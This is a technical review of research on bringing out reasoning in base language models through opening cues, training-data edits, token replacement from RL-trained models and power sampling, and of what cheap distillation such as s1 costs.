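1. Take 30 problems from the MATH training set and find the 20 openings, of one or two tokens, that the model is most likely to write. They used beam search, which extends the most probable openings one token at a time.
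2. Fix each opening in turn and sample 16 answers to each problem.
3. Discard any opening that leaves answers without a final result much more often than no cue does (by more than 10 percentage points).
4. Keep the opening whose answers disagree least.

They measured disagreement with entropy. If $\hat p(a)$ is the share of the 16 attempts that end in answer $a$, then

$$H = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\log_2 \hat p(a)$$

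This is 0 when all 16 attempts agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers. For Olmo-3-7B the average was 0.44 bits with the chosen cue, 1.46 with no cue, and 2.45 when the answer opened with a blank line and the word "Answer".

A model's answers can be consistent and still wrong, so they checked the method by testing 500 openings on MATH-500. The chosen opening ranked eighth, 1.1 points behind the best. The search sampled about 9,600 answers, while each of their own RLVR runs sampled about 154,000. Choosing one of 20 openings adds about 4.3 bits of information in total across all problems, while chain-of-thought decoding adds up to 3.3 bits per problem.

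### Results on seven benchmarks

The table gives pass@1 from 32 attempts per problem. Qwen3-14B's cue was "Alright" followed by a comma. The Olmo RLVR model is the Allen Institute's release, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues trained the Qwen RLVR model themselves for 300 steps on the MATH training problems.

| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B | With cue | After RLVR | Qwen3-14B | With cue | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
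| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| AMC | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 34.3% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| HumanEval (code) | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

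For Qwen, the cue did about as well as RLVR on every mathematics benchmark but lowered the score on code. For Olmo, the cue fell behind RLVR as the problems got harder, and on AIME 2024 it closed only about half of the gap. The cue's 25-point lead on GSM8K is due more to the RLVR model's inconsistency than to the cue, because the RLVR model solved 97% of those problems at least once in 16 attempts, but not reliably.

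The base Olmo model was unreliable in the same way. Without the cue, it solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), and the cue raised this only to 95.4%. On MATH-500, the cue mostly makes the model more consistent on problems it could already solve some of the time. The results differ on AIME 2024, where the RLVR model's pass@16 was 68.6%, compared with 56.6% for the base model with the cue and 51.9% without it.

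These RLVR models are weak compared with full reasoning models. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which the Allen Institute trained on long reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, scored 96.5% on MATH-500, and Qwen3-14B scored 96.8% in its thinking mode. The cue closed 66% of the gap to those scores for Olmo and 59% for Qwen. The share is much smaller on harder problems. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024. A cue raised the 32-billion-parameter base model's score from 32.3% to 42.8%, roughly a fifth of the way to 80.6%, although the two test set-ups differ.

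### What RLVR changes in these models

The probability that a model writes opening $c$ and then continuation $y$, given problem $x$, splits into two factors:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Reinforcement learning could make good openings more likely or improve what follows them. To find out which, Wang, Dravid and colleagues gave the base and RLVR models identical text and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The difference peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. RLVR raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58.

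Small differences could still add up over thousands of tokens, so in another test one Olmo model started an answer and the other finished it. The switch came two tokens after the first blank line.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RLVR model | 43.7% |
| RLVR model | Base model | 77.7% |
| RLVR model | RLVR model | 75.1% |

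The third row is strong evidence that the base model could already continue well from a good opening. The second row is harder to interpret because some of the base model's openings are only a bare answer, which leaves the RLVR model little to improve when it takes over. RLVR also changed more than the opening. Adding the cue to the RLVR model left its AIME 2024 score at about 34%, still 11 points above the base model with the same cue, and that difference must come from later tokens.

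What a model learns about openings during RLVR can be specific to one prompt. After RLVR, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in training and 54.3% with another common prompt. When the cue was supplied under the second prompt, the score rose to 92.4%.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues even got the effect by editing one weight matrix in the last layer. Let $G$ be the gradient of the cue's log-probability with respect to that matrix, and $C$ the average of $hh^{\top}$ over the layer's inputs $h$ on ordinary text. The edit

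$$\Delta W \propto G\,C^{-1}$$

raises the cue's probability as much as possible for a given amount of disturbance to ordinary text. They computed $G$ from ten prompts and scaled the edit until the model wrote the cue 95% of the time. MATH-500 accuracy came close to that of the supplied cue, while the model's ability to predict web text barely changed.

### More than longer answers

The cue changes the style of the answers as well as their accuracy. One problem says that 834 students, two thirds of a school, take music, and asks how many students attend the school. When Olmo's answer opened with "Answer", it gave 1,002 in five tokens. With the cue, it reasoned for 335 tokens and got the correct total, 1,251. The median MATH-500 answer grew from 740 tokens to 1,488, and the share containing a phrase such as "let me check" rose from 49% to 97%. These answers are much closer to long reasoning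 than the few unchecked steps that chain-of-thought decoding found.

That isn't true of every cue. For Qwen3-4B, the search chose "To determine", which raised MATH-500 accuracy from 54.9% to 71.5%. Checking phrases stayed rare, even when the model had also been trained with RLVR. A cue can help just by leading the model into a complete solution.

Extra length alone doesn't explain Olmo's gain. Some openings produced answers about twice as long as the cue did, yet scored lower than using no cue. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues put a random token after the blank line, the answers got longer, but accuracy was between 33% and 47%. They also cut all the answers at various token limits and regraded them, and the cued answers scored higher from 1,000 tokens onward. Without a cue, Olmo-3-7B needed a majority vote over nine answers to match a single cued answer, which took 6.7 times as many tokens.

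Either half of the cue works nearly as well alone. The word "Okay" scored 74.9%, and the full stop and blank line scored 76.6%, because 95% of answers that begin with the blank line go on to "Okay". A single line break scored only 26.2%. It often leads the model to write "Answer" or restate the problem, and those answers are rarely right.

Explicit instructions did worse. An automatic prompt optimiser with access to the correct answers chose an opening in which the model proposes to analyse the problem carefully, and Olmo scored 67.0% with it. The comparison rests on one optimiser run per model.

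The cue also has to come early. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave 69–71% accuracy on MATH-500, against 38% without it. Inserting it at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs lowered accuracy to 23–30%. To see why, Wang, Dravid and colleagues compared the model's internal activations with those it produces when it reads documents from its training data. At every position, "Okay" made the activations resemble those for reasoning traces. The resemblance lasted for at least 128 tokens after an early insertion but faded almost at once after a late one. Perhaps the text has settled into another kind of document by the third paragraph, and one word is not enough to change that. Zhao and colleagues' "wait", inserted by a fixed rule, also lowered accuracy.

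### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

Olmo's developers released their training data, so researchers could look for the source of the cue. The data for mid-training, the late stage of pretraining, includes long reasoning traces generated by other models. In a released 10-billion-token sample of that data, 82.5% of the 148,607 traces begin with "Okay".

This is only a correlation, so Wang, Dravid and colleagues changed the data and repeated the training. They started from the last version of Olmo-3-7B before mid-training and trained it on the sample three times, with the same document order and random seed. The first run used the original text, and the second replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a large set of short question-and-answer documents. The table shows MATH-500 scores, with each opening word placed after a blank line.

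| Opening word | Original data | "Okay" renamed | Renamed, with "Okay" moved to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |
| Alright | 30.9% | 37.8% | 40.1% |

With the original data, a model that had to begin with "Chicken" ignored an algebra problem and invented one about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still completed "A chicken is a" with "bird", so the word had kept its ordinary meaning while gaining a new use at the start of a paragraph.

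Scores are low throughout because 10 billion tokens is a tenth of Olmo's normal mid-training. With the same replacement in the full 100-billion-token mix, the model scored 76.9% with "Chicken", against 18.2% for the unedited model. The edits also raised accuracy without any cue by 9.5 and 12.9 points. This remains unexplained, but it may be because the edited models opened with a worked solution more often.

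"Okay" kept its effect after the renaming removed it from the mid-training data, probably because the model had learned the association earlier. The cue already improved accuracy at the end of ordinary pretraining, when the model tended to follow "Okay" with a comma and a phrase such as "so I'm not sure". Mid-training then made the reasoning after such openings much better. Removing the word changed only how often the model chose it, with its probability after the blank line falling from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. Only giving "Okay" a competing use, at the start of short questions, broke the association.

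"Hmm" opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces but worked as well as "Okay", so a word doesn't need to be common in the traces to work. The model seems to associate hesitant, conversational openings in general with reasoning.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern in SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model. When reasoning traces made up 10% of its late training data, renaming the cue to "Chicken" raised that word's score from 1.4% to 25.8%, and moving "Okay" to questions lowered its score from 25.1% to 2.4%. But the model trained with "Okay" in questions still scored 25.0% when the word followed the special marker that opens a reasoning trace in SmolLM3's data, so the cue's effect depends on what comes just before it as well as on the word.

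In a last edit, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout Olmo's 10-billion-token sample, then asked the model to "Think duck duck goose", with no fixed opening. MATH-500 accuracy with this instruction rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, while accuracy with "Think step by step" rose from 12.2% to 14.9%. Much of the effect of Kojima and colleagues' "step by step" phrase may therefore come from the kinds of text in which it appears, and less from its literal meaning.

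That contrast is easy to overstate. "Step by step" occurs in training text next to solutions that do proceed in steps, and a model trained on "duck duck goose" in all the same places can be expected to treat it as a synonym. The experiment still shows that the wording itself doesn't matter and that a developer can attach reasoning to almost any phrase.

### Reasoning traces inside base models

Many recent base models have learned more than how to predict ordinary text, but much of the case for elicitation depends on the assumption that they have not.

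Olmo 3's training data is the best documented. Ettinger and colleagues list nine sources of "thinking" data in the 100-billion-token mid-training mix. Together they contain about 8.3 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as much text as the s1K dataset. They include traces from Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini, and new ones generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Some of the new traces target particular habits, such as evaluating one's own work and backtracking, partly because Gandhi and colleagues found that such habits help a model learn from reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues say the data was meant to prepare the base model for later reasoning training.

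In a test on an intermediate version of the mix, adding the traces and instruction data while keeping the total size fixed also raised the base model's average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

Other developers disclose less, or in less detail:

| Model | What its developers report | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Nine sources of synthetic reasoning in mid-training | About 8.3 billion tokens |
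| Nemotron 3 Nano | Science questions with traces by a Qwen3 reasoning model | About 31.7 billion tokens |
| A.X K2 | A "Reasoning" category in the later pretraining stages | 3% to 26% of each stage |
| Qwen3 | A stage with more reasoning and synthetic data | Share of traces not given |

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an Nvidia model, describes 4.3 million of these question-and-trace examples in the pretraining data. Nvidia filtered out wording peculiar to the model that wrote the traces and limited each trace to 8,192 characters, so a cue like "Okay" might be weaker in this model. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), reasoning data made up none of the first pretraining stage, 3.06% of the second, and 26.33% and 22.22% of the last two mixtures. Based on the reported stage sizes, that is roughly 130 billion tokens, or 1.6% of the total, though the category may include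 more than long traces.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) matters most here, because several of the experiments on base models use Qwen3. Alibaba pretrained these models on about 36 trillion tokens, including a "Reasoning Stage" of about 5 trillion with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. Older Qwen models generated trillions of the pretraining tokens, but the report's description of the pretraining data does not specify how many were reasoning traces. Qwen3-14B's cue hints that some were, since *Mid-Think* (2026) finds that the outputs of reasoning models, and the datasets built from them, commonly open with "Okay" or "Alright".

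The practice also spreads through shared datasets. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a model that reused about 630 billion tokens of Nvidia's released instruction-style and specialised pretraining data, which included reasoning demonstrations.

By the usual definition these are all still base models, because their developers trained them only to predict the next token. But supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces uses the same objective, so a model pretrained on billions of tokens of QwQ's reasoning has in effect already gone through distillation. When two tokens bring out long reasoning in such a model, the ability was already there, but some of it came from a reasoning model and ultimately from that model's reinforcement learning. Results from older models, such as chain-of-thought decoding on PaLM-2 and Mistral-7B, don't have this problem, but they concern only short reasoning.

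Olmo 3 has one advantage over Qwen for this research. Ettinger and colleagues removed text that matched benchmark questions from the mid-training data, and they released a version trained directly from the base model with RLVR so that others could study reinforcement learning without hidden leakage. But their filter did not remove problems similar to the test problems. The mid-training data includes 100 new variants of each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, with solutions. Olmo was therefore trained on many problems in the style of MATH-500, and the cue may have a larger effect there than on less familiar problems.

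### Where cues fail

Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B. With Olmo's prompt and no examples, the model gave no readable answer in 94% of attempts, and Olmo's cue raised its score only from 0.5% to 2.0%. With four worked examples it scored 18.7%, and every cue they tried lowered that. The search fails on a model that so often gives no readable answer, because it treats a missing answer like any other answer. An opening that never leads to an answer therefore counts as perfect agreement. The opening with the least disagreement was the end-of-text token.

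Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little for a different reason. It already writes out solutions, and it scored 63.3% without a cue and at most 66.1% with one. "Okay" lowered its score by 3 points, or by 12 when the prompt contained worked examples.

Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the two models whose training data is documented to contain reasoning traces, both respond to cues. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both from 2024, respond weakly or not at all. This fits the training-data explanation, but the models differ in many other ways, and Llama has also responded poorly to reinforcement learning and steering.

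The search can miss a good cue. For SmolLM3, it chose "The", which raised the code score from 17.2% to 21.8%. "Okay" would have raised the score to 45.8%, but the model was too unlikely to write it for the search to consider it. The best cue also changes with the prompt, so it has to be found again for each one. After full post-training, the cue helped only when the model didn't already reason at length. It added 1.6 points to Olmo's instruction-tuned version and nothing to its reasoning version. The post-trained Qwen3-14B gained about 6 points with its thinking mode off and nothing with it on.

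The comparisons with RLVR cover only training applied directly to a base model, as in R1-Zero, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that longer pipelines may add abilities that no cue can elicit. They changed words in and around the reasoning traces but did not repeat mid-training without the traces, so their edits can't separate the effect of the traces from that of the 19 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics in the same mix.

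## Replacing 4% of a base model's tokens with an RL-trained model's choices

A fixed two-token opening raised Olmo-3-7B to the level of its RLVR-trained counterpart on MATH-500, but closed only about half the gap on AIME 2024. So on harder problems, some of the gain from reinforcement learning probably comes later in the answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gain comes later by testing several explanations on a base model and its RL-trained version. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on a public set of mathematics problems, after removing any that also appear in AIME 2022 or 2023. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

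### Writing where two models disagree

Their main tool, RL-Replace, runs the base model and the RL-trained model side by side on the same text. At each step it compares the two models' most probable tokens. If they match, the base model samples the next token at a temperature of 0.6. If they differ, RL-Replace writes the RL-trained model's token, whereas Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid only steered the base model there. Both models then continue from the extended text.

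About half of the answers begin roughly like this:

| Step | Base model's top token | RL-trained model's top token | Next token in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To | Alright | Alright |
| 2 | , | , | Sampled from the base model, usually a comma |
| 3 | let | I | I |
| 4 | have | have | Sampled from the base model, usually "have" |

A replacement later in a response can determine whether the final answer is correct. One AIME 2025 problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers $(x, y)$, each between −100 and 100, satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y) = 0$, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The base model failed all 16 attempts. One RL-Replace response first reaches a total of 118. The base model's top token would then start a new section heading, while the RL-trained model's is "Wait". After "Wait", the base model writes most of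 the check itself, finds that (0, 0) belongs to both families, and gives the correct answer, 117. The RL-trained model supplied 84 of the response's 2,085 tokens.

The same kind of replacement doesn't always help. In a geometry problem, "Wait" led to a justified doubt about an assumption, but the answer still relied on it and was wrong.

### How much of the gain it recovers

RL-Replace took about 4% of its tokens from the RL-trained model and scored 18.44% on the 120 problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). It recovered 86% on AIME 2025. Leaked test problems are unlikely to explain the AIME 2025 result, because Qwen3-4B-Base completed none of that exam's questions exactly in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' contamination study. On MATH-500, RL-Replace recovered 107% of the gain for this pair, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

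The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so replacing 4% of them means about 250 replacements per response. Specifying which positions to change takes up to about 1,500 bits. If the RL-trained model's choices are always among the base model's top five, as in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, choosing the tokens takes up to 580 more bits. The final answer to an AIME problem contains only about 10 bits, so the replacements could in principle carry a large part of a solution. Some replacements do change numbers, such as one that corrected a length from 0 to 6 in a coordinate-geometry problem.

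RL-Replace is therefore weaker evidence than a fixed opening word about what the base model can do by itself, but much better evidence about where in an answer the two models differ in ways that matter.

Token replacement also doesn't avoid the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the RL-trained model has to be trained first, and both models then run at every token. Generating 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in one AIME year took more than 7 GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues use the method only as a diagnostic.

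RL-Replace's one advantage over the RL-trained model was variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems at least once and the RL-trained model 61.4%, so the RL-trained model's large lead at one attempt disappeared. RL-Replace solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL-trained model is probably real (interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model may not be (−0.3 to 10.7). With this many attempts, some of the successes will be lucky guesses.

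### The same result in larger models

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, had already found a similar result with Qwen2.5-32B and two RL-trained versions of it. Their method samples from the RL-trained model instead of the base model wherever the two models' next-token probabilities differ by more than a threshold. For the weaker version, replacing 3.9% of the tokens, about 38 per answer, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, the RL-trained model's level. Matching the stronger version's accuracy of about 45% required replacing 7.8% of the tokens, about 280 per answer.

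They also tried the reverse, letting the RL-trained model write and inserting the base model's choices where the two differed most. Replacing about 5% of the tokens lowered the weaker RL-trained model to the base model's accuracy, and replacing about 10% did the same for the stronger one. The inserted tokens mostly looked reasonable to a reader, but the answers still went wrong.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports token replacement tests on AIME 2024 with three RL-trained models built on Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were replaced, whether the RL-trained model's choices replaced the base model's or the reverse. This is evidence against the idea that one or two tokens account for the whole gain in accuracy.

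When Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with supervised fine-tuning on example texts instead of reinforcement learning, its probabilities changed at far more positions, throughout the answer. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that a few steering vectors imitate reinforcement learning much better than they imitate distillation.

### The opening and the later tokens

All 1,920 RL-Replace answers to the AIME problems started with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of that word without any later replacements. They also tested a version that starts with "Alright" and then, wherever the base and RL-trained models disagree, uses the base model's top token instead of sampling.

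| Method | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL-Replace | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The later replacements added 5.2 points to what "Alright" achieved (interval 3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the total gain. Using the base model's own top token at the same places added only 1.5 points. Most of the later benefit therefore comes from the RL-trained model's particular choices rather than from making the base model less random at uncertain moments. The later choices may work better after "Alright" than after another opening, but this experiment can't test that.

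The 35% is less certain than the 5.2 points. Adding one more word from the RL-trained model's usual opening halved the estimate to 17%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. Some of the benefit may also come from the prompt, which used a chat template. In 43% of the answers, the base model's top first token was "Assistant", which suggests that it was continuing the template instead of starting a solution, a problem any sensible first word would fix.

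### Rules for inserting "Wait"

The RL-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Zhang and colleagues tried several rules for inserting reflective words into the base model's answers to see whether this would reproduce the improvement, but every rule failed. Forcing "Wait" whenever the base model started a new heading after a formula lowered pass@1 from 10.00% to 4.48%. Forcing it wherever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens gave 6.25%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Making "Re", the start of words like "Re-examining", more likely without forcing it left accuracy roughly unchanged.

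Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct RL-Replace answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, about 75% were ordinary changes of wording and 12% were mathematical formatting. Opening and pause words, together with "Re", made up less than 3%. Either these few reflective words have a large effect at the right moments, or the many ordinary wording changes matter in combination. Keeping only the reflective replacements would help decide between these explanations, but they leave that test to future work.

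The places where the two models differ turned out to be easy to predict. A small classifier used only the base model's own probabilities and the position in the answer. Given one position from the 10% where the models' predictions differed most and one from the rest, it ranked the pair correctly about 97% of the time. The base model is uncertain at the places where the two differ. This is in tension with the claim that reasoning models mainly "learn when" to use skills, because at the level of single tokens, the base model's uncertainty already shows where a choice matters, and the RL-trained model contributes the choice. The two claims don't directly contradict each other, though, because a model can be uncertain about the next word without knowing that the previous step needs checking.

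### Power sampling

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, making answers that were already likely even more likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tries to get this effect without training. If $p(x)$ is the base model's probability of writing a whole answer $x$, power sampling tries to draw answers in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 4$. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the distribution for each token separately. Suppose a model can give three answers with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and only the last two start with the same token. Power sampling would give the first answer about 61% of the time. At a temperature of 1/4, the model would choose the shared first token 84% of the time, so it would give the first answer only 16% of the time.

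Computing $p(x)^\alpha$ for every possible answer is impossible, so the method writes a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts the new version $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of rewriting $x$ as $x'$. It makes ten such attempts before adding the next block, and in total generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

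Karan and Du raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% of a GRPO-trained version. Ordinary low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, so their more elaborate procedure added only 5.8 of the 25.2 points. The model had also probably memorised much of MATH-500, and favouring its most likely answers could help it recall memorised solutions.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 for three base models, compared with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. That is 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME it brought no consistent gain:

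| Model and exam | Sampling at 0.6 | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.00% | 16.67% | 9.58% | 23.13% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.58% | 13.33% | 13.75% | 22.92% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 20.00% | 16.67% | 26.67% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.83% | 23.33% | 20.42% | 26.25% |

Power sampling also raised the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and nearly doubled the share with no final answer. Repetitive text is very probable under a language model, so a method that searches for probable text will sometimes produce it.

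The test may be unfair to power sampling. Karan and Du split a maximum of 3,072 tokens into 16 blocks of 192. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens but kept 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, so each block was 512 tokens long. Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more attempts. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, restart the text at uncertain positions instead of random ones and report better results than the original method. A variant by Zhang and colleagues that resampled only at such positions scored 9.84% on the 120 AIME problems, no better than the base model, but its algorithm differed from that of Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu.

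### Why the two October studies weigh the opening differently

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, a fixed opening often matched reinforcement learning. In this study, "Alright" recovered only about a third of the gain, but the two studies differ in at least four ways.

The first possible explanation is that the studies used different models. The opening-cue results come mainly from Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, while Zhang and colleagues tested openings only on Qwen3-4B. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Dravid and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, and their cue closed 81% of that model's gap on MATH-500.

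Problem difficulty probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues tried "Alright" only on AIME, and Olmo's cue also fell well short of reinforcement learning there. But with its cue, Qwen3-14B matched its RL-trained version even on AIME 2024, so an opening is sometimes enough for hard problems.

The studies also used different cues: Zhang and colleagues took "Alright" from their RL-trained model's answers, while Wang, Dravid and colleagues searched 20 openings, which did not include "Alright", and selected "To determine" for Qwen3-4B. Neither group tried the other's cue on this model. "To determine" might have little effect in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, since "To" was already the base model's top first token in about half of the answers.

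The last difference is the token limit, which was 31,744 in the opening-cue study and 8,192 here. It is the only difference that either group tested on its own. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues truncated Olmo-3-7B's MATH-500 answers, the cue kept its advantage from 1,000 tokens onward, and the cued model matched the RL-trained model's accuracy at about half the limit. A shorter limit therefore doesn't remove the benefit on MATH-500, but it could still matter on AIME, where answers are longer.

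The RL-trained models also differ in strength, which changes the share that any opening can recover. Wang, Dravid and colleagues' Qwen3-4B, trained for 300 steps on MATH problems, scored 14.8% on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues' version scored 23.1%, though with different prompts.

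## What cheap elicitation costs and how far it spreads reasoning ability

Fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning traces produces a single model that runs on its own, unlike token replacement, and its low cost became the best-known fact about s1. In February 2025, Gizmodo put the cost at less than $50 in cloud credits. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Niklas Muennighoff told TechCrunch the hardware cost about $20.

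### The bill for s1

Both figures are credible as the price of the final training run, which took Muennighoff and colleagues 6.9 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Training on the full pool of 59,000 traces took 394 GPU-hours. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. A one-year contract is impractical for a 26-minute job, so Amazon's price for short prepaid blocks is a useful upper figure. That price was $5.97 an hour, according to an October 2026 update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

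| Training run | H100-hours | At $1.70 | At $2.35 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 1,000 traces | 6.9 | $12 | $16 | $41 |
| Full pool, 59,000 traces | 394 | $670 | $926 | $2,352 |
| 800,000 examples (estimate) | about 5,300 | $9,100 | $12,500 | $31,900 |

The last row is a rough estimate for DeepSeek's distilled models. It assumes the same GPU time per example as the 59,000-trace run, although DeepSeek may have used shorter traces or fewer passes through the data.

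The press figures left out the cost of the starting model. Alibaba says it pretrained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. The s1 run processed 23.5 million over five passes through its data. Since both runs trained the same 32 billion parameters, pretraining took about 770,000 times as much computation. At s1's cost per token, that would be about $12 million. Alibaba probably paid less per token, because large pretraining runs usually use chips more efficiently, but pretraining still cost millions. Instruction tuning added to that cost.

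The press also left out the cost of the teacher model, Gemini Flash Thinking, and of the experiments along the way. Google has not published what Gemini Flash Thinking cost to build, and s1 could not exist without that model. Among the experiments, the comparison run on the full pool alone used 57 times as much GPU time as s1.

Whether these omissions matter depends on which cost the reader wants to know. Someone who can download Qwen2.5 for free and has access to a model that displays its reasoning can repeat the last step for the price of a meal. The figure is of very little use for estimating the cost of creating a reasoning model without either of these models.

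### More examples and better teachers

Two other open models from early 2025, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, each trained on 17,000 examples. Sky-T1 learned from traces by Alibaba's QwQ and scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 and 82.4% on MATH-500, below s1 on both. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1's starting model, did better than Sky-T1 on MATH-500 (84.0%) without training on reasoning traces. Bespoke-32B learned from DeepSeek-R1 and scored 63.3% on AIME and 93.0% on MATH-500. It solved six more AIME problems than Sky-T1 with the same number of examples, which again suggests that the teacher matters more than the amount of data. Most of these scores come from the developers' own reports, so the test set-ups differ.

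DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 800,000 examples, solved about seven more AIME 2024 problems than s1 and cost perhaps $12,000 more to train. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it, and LIMO later came within about one problem using 2,000. The saving from using fewer examples is trivial for a company, and the small datasets are more valuable as evidence of what the starting model already knew.

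### The level that cheap recipes reached

The s1 paper's abstract reports that the model beat o1-preview by up to 27% in relative terms. On AIME 2024, s1-32B scored 56.7% with forced extensions and o1-preview scored 44.6%, a difference of 12 points, or between three and four problems. ETCentric's *Reasoning Model Competes with Advanced AI at a Lower Cost* (2025) relayed a stronger claim, that s1 performed comparably to o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and coding. This overstated s1's performance, since o1 and R1 both scored at least 17 points higher on AIME 2024.

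Later recipes came closer to o1. After training on LIMO's 800 examples, the same starting model scored slightly higher than o1 on MATH-500 and came within 7 points of it on GPQA. But none of the prompts, cues, steering vectors or small datasets covered so far raised a model without reasoning training to the 74.4% on AIME 2024 that OpenAI reported for o1 in September 2024.

These tests no longer separate strong models from weak ones. Even the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3-7B-Think solves nearly all of MATH-500, which Qwen models have probably partly memorised. Interest has moved to other abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that competitors trying to extract abilities from its Claude models mainly targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, which means working through a long task in many steps. The experiments on minimal elicitation mostly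 measured mathematics, science questions and short programs. Their results give no evidence that a minimal recipe comes near a current frontier model.

### Hiding the traces

Muennighoff and colleagues could build s1 because Google let users see Gemini's reasoning. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning since o1. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, its systems send the full reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to store the reasoning, but the customer holds an encrypted copy. In July 2026, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report.

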